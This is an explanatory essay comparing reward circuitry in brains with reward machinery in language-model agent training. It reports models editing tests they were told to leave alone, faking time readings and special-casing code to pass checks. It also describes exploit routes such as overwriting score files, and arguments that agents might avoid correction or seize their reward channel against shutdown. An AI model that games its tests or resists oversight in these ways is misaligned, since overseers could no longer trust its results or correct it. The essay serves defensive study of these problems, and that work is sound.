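# Keeping reward machinery out of the learner's reach, in brains and in language-model training

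## What reward machinery is and how a learner can reach it

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, something scores the result, and that score, called the reward, changes how the learner acts next time. Animals learn partly in this way, and so do many AI systems, including language models trained to write and run code. The method works as intended only while the score reflects how well the learner does the task. A learner may also be able to raise its score by interfering with the scoring instead of doing the task better.

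In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner described an experiment in which rats could press a lever to send current through a wire in their brains. The lever delivered no food or water, yet the rats pressed it repeatedly. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues cite this as a real case of a learner gaining access to its own reward, and add that the rats neglected eating and sleeping.

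The other case comes from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which gave language models coding tasks with tests that no correct program could pass. One test for a Python library wrongly required two references to the same thing to be different. The instructions told the model not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote the test to require the opposite, added a comment defending the change, and passed. The comment was right about Python, but the edit broke the instructions. This was an evaluation, so passing did not change the model. In training, the same pass would have counted as a success and made such edits more likely.

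### The terms

The learner is the part of the system that chooses actions and is changed by reward. In language-model training it is called the policy and consists of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Reward machinery is everything that turns what happened into a reward. In the coding case, it is the test file, the program that runs it and whatever carries the result back to the trainer.

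Insulation is the degree to which a learner's own actions cannot alter its reward machinery. A rat in a field is well insulated because its paws cannot reach the neurons that carry reward. Olds and Milner's wire removed much of that insulation. A separation is an engineered measure that increases insulation, such as running the tests on files that the model cannot edit.

Reward tampering means raising reward by changing the reward machinery or its inputs instead of doing the task. Everitt and colleagues use the term similarly, restricting it to improper influence on the reward process and excluding the "gaming" of a reward function that still works as written. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes tampering more loosely, as optimisation that exploits the feedback channel and produces illusory gains, which could include some gaming.

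### Inputs, rule and delivery channel

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the information a reward function receives from tampering with the function itself, which for them includes both its code and its output. Separating code from output is useful because protecting one does not protect the other. Reward machinery then has three parts: the inputs it reads, the rule it applies and the channel that delivers the result.

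The inputs to a brain's reward machinery include signals from the senses, and people deliberately feed it false signals. Everitt and colleagues give the everyday example of virtual reality, in which a headset shows the wearer a more interesting place than the one they are in. A scoring program can also receive false input. Zhong and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that systems such as OpenAI's o3 had replaced the time function a scoring program relied on, so the program applied its usual rule to false time readings.

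The rule determines how much reward a given input earns. In a brain, hunger is part of the rule. The same bread is worth more after a day without food, so a person who skips lunch in order to enjoy dinner has changed the rule. In a training run, the rule is code, which a learner with edit permission can rewrite, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. The code is often within reach simply because of where it is stored. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) point out in *RewardHackingAgents* that in machine-learning projects the evaluation script may be in the same workspace as the training script that the agent has to improve.

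Delivery is the last step, in which a reward of an already settled amount reaches the learner. In a brain, electrodes and some drugs act on this step directly, regardless of sensory input. On a computer, the reward may be delivered through a small text file. Harbor, a framework for running agents on computer tasks, requires a test script to write the reward as a number to a file in the agent's own environment, according to its *Overview*. If the agent has left a process running that overwrites this file at the right moment, the reward can be false even when the tests are sound.

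### Tampering, weak tests and leaked answers

Tampering is one form of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task. A coding problem used by Zhong and colleagues shows what the term covers. The model must write a function that counts the whole numbers between two limits that are divisible by *k* and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the limits 10 and 20 and *k* = 3, the answer is 2, because 12 and 18 qualify and 15 does not. The original tests check this case and a handful of others.

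Suppose the model's function wrongly returns 3. If the model changes the expected value in the test file from 2 to 3, it has tampered with the rule. If it leaves the tests alone and writes a function that returns 2 for exactly these inputs, and handles the other test cases the same way, it has found a weak-test exploit, because the test is intact but inadequate. Suppose instead that someone left a reference solution in the project folder and the model copies it. The function is then correct and the test is adequate, but the trainer still can't tell from the pass whether the model can solve the problem.

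Leaks of this kind are easy to create. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) warns that anything a task's author builds into the starting environment is generally open to the agent. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) treats finding a hidden solution and reading the tests as two common hacks. (Reading the tests counts as a hack only where the designer meant to hide them.)

Weak tests seem to be even more common, at least in tasks written by a language model. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated such tasks for *Tmax*, a public recipe for training agents that work through a command line, and had another model inspect them. That model flagged 76.4% of the tasks for having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for leaking the answer in the starting files. Both figures are from before the researchers ran a repair pass on the tasks.

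The labels matter because the problems they name need different remedies. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave newer models impossible tasks and found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, every time by special-casing its code to fit the faulty test. It never left an edited test behind, although the set-up allowed edits. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, edited the contradictory test in 9 of 12 pilot runs and disclosed the edits in its reports. Its instructions did not forbid them. Locking the test file would have blocked Qwen's edits but prevented none of Sonnet's passes.

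Some cases could count as either a weak test or a changed rule. Zhong and colleagues found GPT-5 writing a class of object that counts as equal to any string, so a test comparing it with two different strings passed both times. The test file was intact, but its comparison now ran the model's own code. The classification depends on whether "the rule" means the text of the test or what the computer does when the test runs.

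### The prediction error

The raw reward is not quite what teaches a learner. In the standard theory the teaching signal is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward previously expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here δ (delta) is the prediction error and r is the reward just received. The state s is the situation the learner was in, and s′ is the one it has moved to. V(s) and V(s′) are the learner's estimates of the total future reward from each state. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. Only r is a new evaluation of events by the reward machinery, since V(s) and V(s′) are predictions from past experience.

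Suppose a rat hears a tone and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. γ is 0.9, and after some training the rat values the tone at 0.5 and the quiet wait before it at 0. When the tone sounds, the rat has no juice yet but expects more reward than it did before, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. When the juice comes, the trial ends and the rat expects nothing further, so δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The outcome was better than predicted, so with a learning rate of 0.2 the tone's value rises by 0.2 × 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.6. Over many trials the value approaches 1, and the error when the juice arrives approaches 0. If the experimenter had withheld the juice on the trial above, δ would have been −0.5 and the tone's value would have fallen.

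Many neuroscientists attribute this signal to neurons that release dopamine. A large share of the dopamine neurons involved in reward learning are in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a region of the midbrain. Their fibres run forward through a tract called the medial forebrain bundle to the nucleus accumbens, deep in the forebrain, and to the prefrontal cortex. Taste and other senses influence the VTA through several relays. The hypothalamus, which tracks hunger and thirst, also influences the VTA and helps set how much a given taste is worth. On the standard account, a burst of dopamine strengthens recently active connections, which makes the animal more likely to repeat what it just did, and a dip has the opposite effect. This account is simplified, because dopamine also affects movement and motivation, and because the tissue is continuous, so researchers have to choose where to draw the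 border between learner and machinery.

### One episode of agentic training

Agentic training is reinforcement learning in which a language model acts over many steps with tools, files and commands. In Ivison and colleagues' recipe, each task includes an instruction, source files, a specification of the software environment, and a set of tests. The tests serve as the verifier, the program that scores the work. The model may make up to 64 tool calls, most of them shell commands. Reward depends only on the outcome, not on the individual steps.

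The commands run in the learner's workspace, a container, which is a closed-off software environment with its own files. The learner usually runs outside it. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes agents that send commands into the container from outside. The table lists the steps, with the scoring arranged as in Harbor's basic design.

| Step | What happens | In the learner's workspace? |
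|---|---|---|
| Task | The framework starts a container and gives the model its instruction | Yes, for every file in the container |
| Tool calls | The model sends commands, which read, write and run files | Yes |
| Finished files | The model stops, and its work passes to the verifier (the handoff) | Yes |
| Verifier | A test script runs on what the model left behind | Yes, though the tests may arrive only now |
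| Score | The script writes a number to a file, and the framework reads it | Yes, until the framework has read it |
| Weight update | The trainer compares scores and adjusts the model's weights | No |

So the verifier runs inside the workspace, even though the learner should not be able to change it, while the weights that training is meant to change stay outside. Copying the tests in at the last moment helps, because the model cannot edit them beforehand, but they still run on programs and libraries that the model may have changed. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* lists exploits that include patching a programming language's standard library and replacing system programs. Such openings are not rare. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three leading models told to look for shortcuts found them in 22% of 1,860 command-line tasks,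 though this does not show how often models would exploit them unprompted.

The weight update also uses a form of prediction error. Ivison and colleagues have the model attempt each task 32 times, and methods of the kind they use compare each attempt's score with the group average, which serves roughly as V(s). If 24 attempts pass with a score of 1 and 8 fail with 0, the average is 0.75, and each pass counts as 0.25 better than expected. If the task is too hard for the model, and 31 attempts fail while one passes by tampering, the average is about 0.03, and the tampered attempt counts as 0.97 better than expected. Before any rescaling, it is reinforced nearly four times as strongly as an honest pass on the easier task. If all 32 attempts had failed, none would have been reinforced or discouraged, and the recipe discards such groups. Rare tampering is therefore reinforced most strongly on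 the tasks where honest attempts fail.

### The body and the second machine

A brain's reward depends on its body as well as on outside events. Hunger, thirst and illness all change what an outcome is worth, and the circuitry that evaluates outcomes has to stay in the same skull as the learner and share its blood supply. In a training run, the verifier can be separated from the learner. Harbor offers a mode in which the verifier runs in a separate container and receives only copies of named files, so processes the agent left running do not carry over. The task must then save everything the verifier needs to those files. Even a verifier on another machine, though, still reads files that the learner wrote.

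Researchers disagree about how to prevent a learner from tampering with its reward. Some would compute reward where the learner cannot act. Everitt and colleagues doubt that this isolation will hold as agents become more capable, and would design the learner so that it has nothing to gain from tampering. Others hold that reward shapes a learner without becoming its goal, in which case a learner able to tamper may have no reason to. Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can remove the incentive to tamper from a system that still does useful work.

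## The case for computing reward where the learner cannot act

Reward can only reinforce what a learner has done. If no command available to a model can change the test file, no attempt will pass because of an edited test, so training will never make such edits more likely. This argument for isolation holds regardless of what the learner wants or understands, as long as the reward machinery is out of its reach.

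Isolation keeps tampering from raising the reward, and training also discourages some of the failed tries. In the earlier group of 32 attempts, 24 pass and the average score is 0.75. Suppose one of the eight failures spent its time trying to overwrite the score file and could not. That attempt scores 0.75 below the average, so training discourages it. But a model that solves the task properly and also tries in vain to overwrite the file still earns full reward, and the update reinforces everything it did, including the try at tampering.

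The realistic version of the view is that the learner should be unable to alter the reward rule or the channel that delivers the reward, and should affect the machinery's inputs only through its work. Some influence is unavoidable because the learner's finished work is one of those inputs. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, describes the brain as having nearly this design.

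### Two subsystems

In *Two subsystems*, revised in January 2026, Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the brain to a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He presents the 90% figure as a hypothesis in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*. These regions "learn from scratch", meaning their outputs are useless at first and become useful only through experience. He calls the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the steering subsystem. Evolution has wired most of it in advance. It runs reflexes and bodily functions and sends the learning subsystem its rewards. So the learning subsystem is roughly the learner, and the steering subsystem contains most of the reward machinery.

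To follow an innate rule, the brain must be able to detect the thing the rule applies to. A mouse should run when it sees a dark shape expanding overhead, because the shape is often a bird. The genome cannot attach the running response to neurons in the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its categories from experience, and nothing fixes in advance which neurons will come to represent a looming bird, or whether any will. The steering subsystem therefore has its own visual processor, the superior colliculus in the midbrain. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the colliculus as a mostly innate system that detects motion, faces and threats, even before the learning subsystem has learned what a face looks like. Taste also has two processing areas, one in the cortex and one in the brainstem.

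Giving the reward rule its own senses also protects it from changes in what the learner believes. If reward depended on whichever cortical neurons represented sweet food, any learning that changed what those neurons represented would change what the animal found rewarding. A rule with its own detectors stays the same when beliefs change. For example, a visitor on a glass floor high above a street may be quite sure that the glass will hold and still feel afraid.

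Some rewards do depend on learned ideas. People feel shame when they make a mistake in front of a colleague they admire, and no innate detector picks out colleagues. Byrnes proposes that the brain handles such cases with circuits he calls Thought Assessors, mostly in and around the striatum. Each one learns to predict one signal in the steering subsystem. An assessor for salt, for example, makes its predictions from activity in the cortex, and the real signal from the tongue corrects its errors. In time it responds to whatever usually comes before salt. The steering subsystem then receives something like a single number for how strongly the animal expects salt, without the reasoning behind it.

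How this number is trained strongly affects the risk of tampering. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, an older post that he now marks as deprecated, Byrnes considered a different design, in which the cortex sends the salt signal itself and is rewarded for sending it when salt is on the tongue. He became sceptical because the cortex could also learn to send the signal whenever the body was short of salt, even when no salt was coming, and be rewarded for it. Training an assessor by correction doesn't create this incentive, because a false prediction only produces an error, which learning then reduces. Letting a model report its own test results has the same flaw as the design Byrnes came to distrust.

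### The salt-starved rat

Byrnes's main example comes from Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. The experimenters fitted each rat with a tube that squirted liquid into its mouth. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound before each squirt of 9% salt solution, which is about three times as salty as seawater. A different lever on the opposite wall came out before sugar water, and a third was followed by no liquid. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

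One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe sodium shortage, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day the salt lever came out with no salt solution after it, and on its first appearance the rats went to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Once the rats had recovered their normal sodium balance, the salt lever lost most of its appeal, although they had not tasted the 9% solution again.

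A learner that relied only on stored values would have stayed away. Suppose training had left the salt lever with a value of −0.5, and γ is 0.9 as before. When the lever appears, the prediction error is δ = 0 + 0.9 × (−0.5) − 0 = −0.45, which means the rat's prospects are worse than expected. The rat would have to taste the solution in its new bodily state, perhaps several times, before the value turned positive. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates a cue's appeal when the animal meets it again, by combining what the animal has learned with its current bodily state.

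Byrnes proposes in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) that the Thought Assessors predict on both days that salt is about to arrive, and that the steering subsystem has an innate rule that salt is good when the body lacks it. On the second day, the steering subsystem therefore responds to this prediction with a positive signal. In the equation, this roughly means that the lever's appearance now brings a reward itself. If that reward is 1, δ becomes 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, and the rat approaches.

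Recordings from dopamine neurons fit the idea that bodily state changes the reward. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, tasting salt lowered the activity of VTA dopamine neurons below baseline in rats with normal sodium levels, but in sodium-depleted rats it produced larger peaks than sugar did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models such responses by giving an ordinary reinforcement learner a "drive" that grows as the body moves away from its ideal state.

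In a simple model of this kind, reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces the drive. Let the drive be the square of the distance from the ideal sodium level. For a rat already at that level, one unit of salt raises the drive from 0 to 1, a reward of −1. For a rat three units short, the same salt lowers the drive from 9 to 4, a reward of 5. The formula is the same in both cases, but the reward depends on the body's sodium level. A rat cannot change that level just by deciding to, and actions such as eating or avoiding salt change it slowly and through the body.

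The experiment shows that a new bodily state changed the rats' behaviour before they could learn anything new about the salt, but it doesn't show where in the brain the change happened. Robinson and Berridge measured a protein that marks recently active neurons, and found large increases in both the VTA and the nucleus accumbens when the salt lever and the sodium shortage coincided. Byrnes's division puts those two regions on opposite sides. Byrnes also offers a rival explanation that needs no innate rule about salt. Ordinary feed is slightly salty, and the rats had probably been slightly short of salt at times, so they might have generalised from those meals. He thinks this is less likely but worth checking.

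Another experiment seems at first to suggest the opposite. In work that Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine reviewed in 2002, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then disconnected the lever and chain and tested the rats when they were thirsty instead of hungry. Only rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty clearly preferred the lever; the others pressed it no more than they pulled the chain.

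Byrnes suspects that timing explains the difference. The salt solution had arrived the instant the lever withdrew, but a rat that wanted sugar water had to press the lever and then walk to the dispenser. He thinks bodily predictions fade over a few seconds and a few steps, so the expectation of a drink never reached the steering subsystem. In a related result that supports him, rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing a lever for food but seldom opened the flap to get at it, as if their lack of hunger counted only at the last step. If Byrnes is right, the thirsty rats' brains contained everything needed for the better choice, but in two separate places, and the narrow connection between them, which protects the rule, also kept useful information out.

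### Cell types and the disputed border

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, look for the division between learning and steering in the brain's cells. Recent atlases of the mouse brain have sorted its neurons into thousands of types by the genes they use. Most of the variety is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. Chen and Macosko propose that a learning system can grow by copying the same units, while a system of innate rules needs special parts for each rule. Swallowing, for example, requires coordinating dozens of muscles with breathing. They estimate that in learning regions the number of cell types rises more slowly than the number of neurons, and that in steering regions it rises faster.

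Chen and Macosko posted their paper as a preprint in February 2026, before peer review. They credit Byrnes with inspiring the subsystem idea and thank him for help with the writing, so the paper is not independent support for his view. The atlas findings are better supported than the interpretation. But the cortex could still influence a hypothalamus full of specialised cells, so cell counts are weak evidence of insulation. Chen and Macosko also note that puberty, body fat and social dominance can alter the strength of innate drives. An animal that eats more or wins fights may therefore change its own reward rule to some extent.

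Many neuroscientists distrust any account of the brain as a new part on top of an old one. The best-known version is Paul MacLean's "triune brain", with a reptilian core, a limbic layer and a neocortex on top. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen criticized it in a 2020 article titled "Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside". Byrnes agrees that the triune brain is wrong. He says he divides the brain by which parts learn from scratch, not by their age, and that the earliest vertebrates already had both kinds. His learning subsystem includes the striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, which lie below the cortex, though he once drew the line at the neocortex.

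Wiring between the subsystems is a more direct challenge, because the dopamine system takes input from the learner. *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum form an anatomically distinct subclass* (Menegas, Bergan and colleagues, 2015) traced direct inputs to dopamine neurons in mice and found that most groups of these neurons received dense clusters of input from the ventral striatum, which is part of the learning subsystem. *A Whole-Brain Connectivity Map of VTA and SNc Glutamatergic and GABAergic Neurons* found that several areas of the cortex send direct inputs to other neurons in the same midbrain regions, and these neurons can influence the dopamine neurons next to them.

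Such connections are to be expected on Byrnes's account, because the prediction error depends partly on the learner's own estimates, which have to reach the circuitry that computes it. This input does not give the learner control as long as the steering subsystem can overrule the prediction and later events correct it. But Byrnes concedes that the learned prediction can sometimes determine the actual signal entirely, with the steering subsystem deferring to it. The learner's own estimate then serves as the reward, and the insulation depends on how soon a correction arrives. We cannot tell from anatomy how much a person could use this to influence their own reward.

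### Least privilege, a trusted scorer and a narrow handoff

Engineers can separate a learner from its reward machinery much more sharply than any brain does. Under the computer-security principle of least privilege, each program gets only the permissions its job requires. A coding agent has to read its instructions, edit source files and run them. It does not need permission to write to the tests, replace the libraries the tests load or change the file that holds the score. Designers who withhold these permissions do not need to foresee each exploit, because an agent that cannot write to the tests cannot rewrite them by any method, including those nobody has thought of.

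The table sets Byrnes's picture of the brain beside the engineering version.

| What the design needs | In the brain, on Byrnes's account | In agentic training |
|---|---|---|
| A rule the learner cannot edit | Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem | Tests and scoring code outside the workspace |
| Independent inputs | The superior colliculus and the brainstem's taste area | The scorer's own clock, libraries and system programs |
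| A narrow report from the learner | Predictions that real signals correct | Named output files, which the scorer treats as data |
| A protected delivery channel | Dopamine neurons that the learner influences but does not command | A score that the framework records outside the workspace |

A scorer can be trusted only if everything it relies on is also out of the learner's reach. In the case METR found, for example, o3 replaced the time function, but a scorer with its own clock would still have measured the true time. The scorer also has to fail closed, which means giving no reward when it crashes, times out or receives malformed input. Otherwise a learner that cannot forge a passing score may be able to get one by breaking the scorer.

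The handoff is harder to design because the learner's work is often itself a program. In the earlier task of counting numbers between two limits, if the scorer loads the model's function into its own process, the model's code runs with the scorer's permissions, and keeping the tests in another container gives little protection. A safer scorer sends the limits to a disposable container, runs the function there, accepts only a whole number in return, and compares that number with the right answer in its own process. The same approach would have stopped GPT-5's object that counted as equal to any string, because a scorer that accepts only plain text doesn't receive the object's custom rule for equality.

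A narrow handoff also limits what engineers can measure. If the task is to start a web server and keep it running, a scorer that receives only copied files can't check whether the server works. The designer must either let the scorer contact the server, which widens the handoff, or accept weaker evidence.

### Predictions for brains and agents

If insulation is what keeps brains on task, people should have only weak control over their reward circuitry by thought alone. Any effect should come through learned predictions and fade when the predicted events don't happen. Experiments on voluntary control of dopamine regions can test this. Drugs and electrodes should have much stronger effects because they bypass the circuitry's normal inputs, even in animals and people who had shown no sign of seeking such a route. If people can easily raise their own reward at will but mostly don't, that would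 count against the view, because something other than lack of access would be stopping them.

Closing one of an agent's routes to the reward machinery should nearly eliminate successful tampering through that route, even if the model and instructions stay the same. Agents should still exploit weak tests and use leaked answers, and may do so more often if those are the easiest options left. If capable models keep getting around restrictions that their designers thought were secure, the argument can no longer assume that reward can be computed where the learner cannot act.

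The view also predicts a difference that should outlast training. Suppose one copy of a model is trained with its scorer out of reach and another with its scorer in the workspace. The first copy was never rewarded for tampering, so it should tamper less when both are given a new task with the scorer exposed. If it tampers just as often, something other than the reward it received in that training must have caused the habit.

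## The case for removing the incentive to tamper

A barrier protects the reward machinery only from the actions it blocks, and a more capable learner can find more ways past it. Everitt and colleagues therefore do not expect isolation to "scale indefinitely with agent capabilities", so they would change the training objective instead. Researchers can check this forecast by testing separation against stronger models.

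The argument relies on the concept of instrumental goals, which are things worth bringing about only because they lead to reward. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. A coding agent that can rewrite its tests, and scores higher when it does, meets both conditions. Isolation prevents the agent from rewriting its tests, while a new objective would mean that rewriting them no longer raises its reward.

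### Drawing the routes to reward

A causal influence diagram shows what can affect what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's choices, circles for facts about the world, and diamonds for the quantities the agent tries to maximise. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent can observe when it makes that choice.

In a diagram of a coding agent editing a file, an arrow runs from the edit (a square) to whether the program works (a circle), and another runs from there to the score (a diamond). The agent could also change the colours of the text editor, but it has no reason to, because no path of arrows leads from the colours to the score. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's choices to a diamond. A missing path therefore rules out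 the incentive, but a path can exist without creating one, because its effect may be too small to matter or may lower the reward.

For tampering, let A₁ be the agent's first action, S₂ the state of the world afterwards, Θ₂ (theta) the reward rule then in force, and R₂ the reward. Two paths lead from the action to the reward:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The agent does some of the task on the upper path, and the rule rewards the result. On the lower path, the agent changes the rule so that it gives more reward for the same state of the world. Isolation tries to cut the arrow from A₁ to Θ₂ by putting the rule out of reach. Everitt and colleagues would leave that arrow in place and cut the one from Θ₂ to R₂. Cutting this second arrow does not depend on the strength of a barrier, because the designer decides what the agent maximises, but it does depend on training producing an agent with that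 objective.

### Scoring the future with today's rule

Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. His solution was to have the program judge every plan by the reward function it had at the time of planning. In symbols, an ordinary agent choosing an action at time k maximises the first of these sums, and Schmidhuber's kind of agent maximises the second:

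Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Both sums run over the future steps t, and only the subscript on Θ differs. R(Sₜ; Θ) is the reward that rule Θ gives to the state Sₜ. An action taken now can change the rule at every later step, but it can't change the rule in force when the agent chose. Everitt and colleagues use the term current-reward-function optimisation for scoring future states by that current rule.

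*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, studies reward tampering in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward rule is part of the grid, and the agent's moves can change it. Suppose the grid has one diamond and two rocks. The rule gives +1 for a diamond in the goal area and −1 for a rock, and the agent can flip the sign for rocks. For simplicity, only the final score counts.

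| Plan | In the goal area at the end | Score by the final rule | Score by the starting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push in the diamond | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the sign for rocks, then push in everything | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

The ordinary agent prefers the second plan, by 3 to 1. The current-rule agent prefers the first, by 1 to −1, although it could flip the sign just as easily. In the experiment, the ordinary agent quickly found the tampering route and collected more reward, while the current-rule agent did much better at collecting diamonds.

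The method needs an agent that can apply the reward function to situations that have not happened yet. In the experiment, Everitt and colleagues trained one estimate of how many diamonds would reach the goal and another for rocks, and used the current rule to determine which the agent should maximise. This design removes the agent's incentive to change the rule but does not protect the rule from damage. If the agent changed the rule by accident, it would start collecting rocks.

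### When the rule needs correcting

In another version of the grid, the starting rule is wrong. It gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, and the user will correct it if the agent passes the user's square. An agent that judges plans by its current rule has a reason to stay away. If it passes the user, the corrected rule will lead it to push in the diamond and leave the rocks, which the starting rule scores at −1. If it walks around the user, it can bring in both rocks and score 2. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent doesn't tamper with the rule but also avoids having it corrected.

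A variant avoids the problem by choosing each action on the false assumption that its later selves will keep following its current rule whatever happens. The agent therefore expects to lose nothing by being corrected. It does not go around the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect a good rule from accidents. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice between the two variants to the designer, who must decide whether accidental damage or blocked corrections would be worse.

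A third design treats the user's feedback as evidence about what the user wants. Such an agent goes to the user for feedback as early as it can, provided it trusts the information, and may press too hard for answers. If its model of the user is wrong, it may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

These results also assume that the rule affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the rule, the agent may want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues expect real cases to meet such assumptions only partly.

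### False inputs and the delusion box

Judging plans by today's rule doesn't remove the agent's incentive to falsify its inputs. In a third grid, the agent sees only four squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to that view, as if taping small pictures to a camera lens. Four fakes earn 4, while pushing in the one real diamond earns 1. The fakes score higher even under today's rule, because it counts the diamonds in the agent's view whether or not they are real.

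In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the extreme case, a thought experiment in which a highly capable agent builds a "delusion box" around itself and its reward function to control everything the reward function receives. If the agent shares its senses with the reward function, it has a reason not to do this, because false inputs would also deprive it of information it needs to act.

Everitt and colleagues point out that this restraint disappears when the reward function has its own sensors. The learner can then feed the reward function false signals without blinding itself. This is a problem for the case for isolation, which recommends independent inputs, because they are an improvement only if the learner can't reach them.

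In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. An agent that has taped four pictures to its lens can still predict that the goal area is empty, so a rule based on this belief gives it a reward of 0. The agent has to use its current predictive model as well as the current rule, because otherwise it could gain by corrupting its own beliefs.

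Someone then has to write a rule that reads the agent's beliefs correctly. One predictive model might record 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained one might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A rule written for the first model would reward the opposite behaviour in the second. An agent that plans for this may resist further training of its predictive model, just as the agent in the grid avoided the user. Reading a large neural network's beliefs means interpreting its internal activity, which is itself hard.

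### The number on the box

All these remedies rely on a reward function that the agent can consult. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that must learn from experience what its reward depends on. Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

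Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits two hypotheses. Its reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the first hypothesis. Under the second, the agent's best plan is to gain lasting control of what the camera sees.

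An agent already almost certain of full reward would still have a reason to raise that probability, in Cohen's example from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. People spend effort on such a gain only if it seems worth the trouble, but an agent that simply maximises reward has no such limit unless someone builds one in. Cohen therefore expects it to use all available resources to protect its reward, including from people who might switch it off.

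The table lists five of the assumptions with the main doubts about each, most of which Cohen raises himself.

| Assumption | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A policy for a narrow task may do well without any such reasoning |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of testing its hypotheses | Cohen has designed an agent that does not plan this way |
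| It does not start out finding the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis | For a chess program, "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| Testing the hypotheses is cheap | An agent that can only move chess pieces has almost no way to run the test |
| Some course of action would give it control over its reward | Physical protection might rule this out, though Cohen thinks an advanced agent might overcome it |

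The last assumption concerns the struggle that would follow. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any winnable game. An agent only about as capable as its overseers could not rely on winning, so the argument applies to systems much stronger than its first four assumptions require.

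The interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards were false. Cohen replied that someone would have to send that message too, perhaps by pressing a button. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is what the camera records whenever nobody is pressing the button, which again fits all the data. He allows that enough complications of this kind might make the camera hypothesis too complex for the agent to give it much weight, and would like someone to study this.

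Another objection is that an agent may underrate plans to tamper with its reward. *Reward Function Design* points out that agents which make complex plans generally evaluate them with a learned estimate of value, not with the reward function itself. Training fits this estimate to past rewards, so it can be wrong about situations unlike any in training. Seizing the camera would be such a situation, and the agent may rate that plan poorly even though it would bring high reward. Some researchers go further and deny that training by reward makes reward an agent's goal at all.

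Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to prevent tampering. One is to make the agent myopic, so that it cares only about its next reward and has no reason to follow a plan that brings reward only later. Such an agent also can't do much long-term work unless someone else supplies the foresight. Researchers at DeepMind have tested two designs in which an overseer does this.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

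*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) replaces reward with approval, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, given its long-term consequences. Because approval already accounts for those consequences, the agent only has to maximise it one step at a time. An agent could still tamper with the approval score if it could do so in a single action.

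To prevent this, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training adjusts the policy only for the action it asked about. If the action it carries out corrupts the score, the false approval goes to whatever action the agent happened to ask about.

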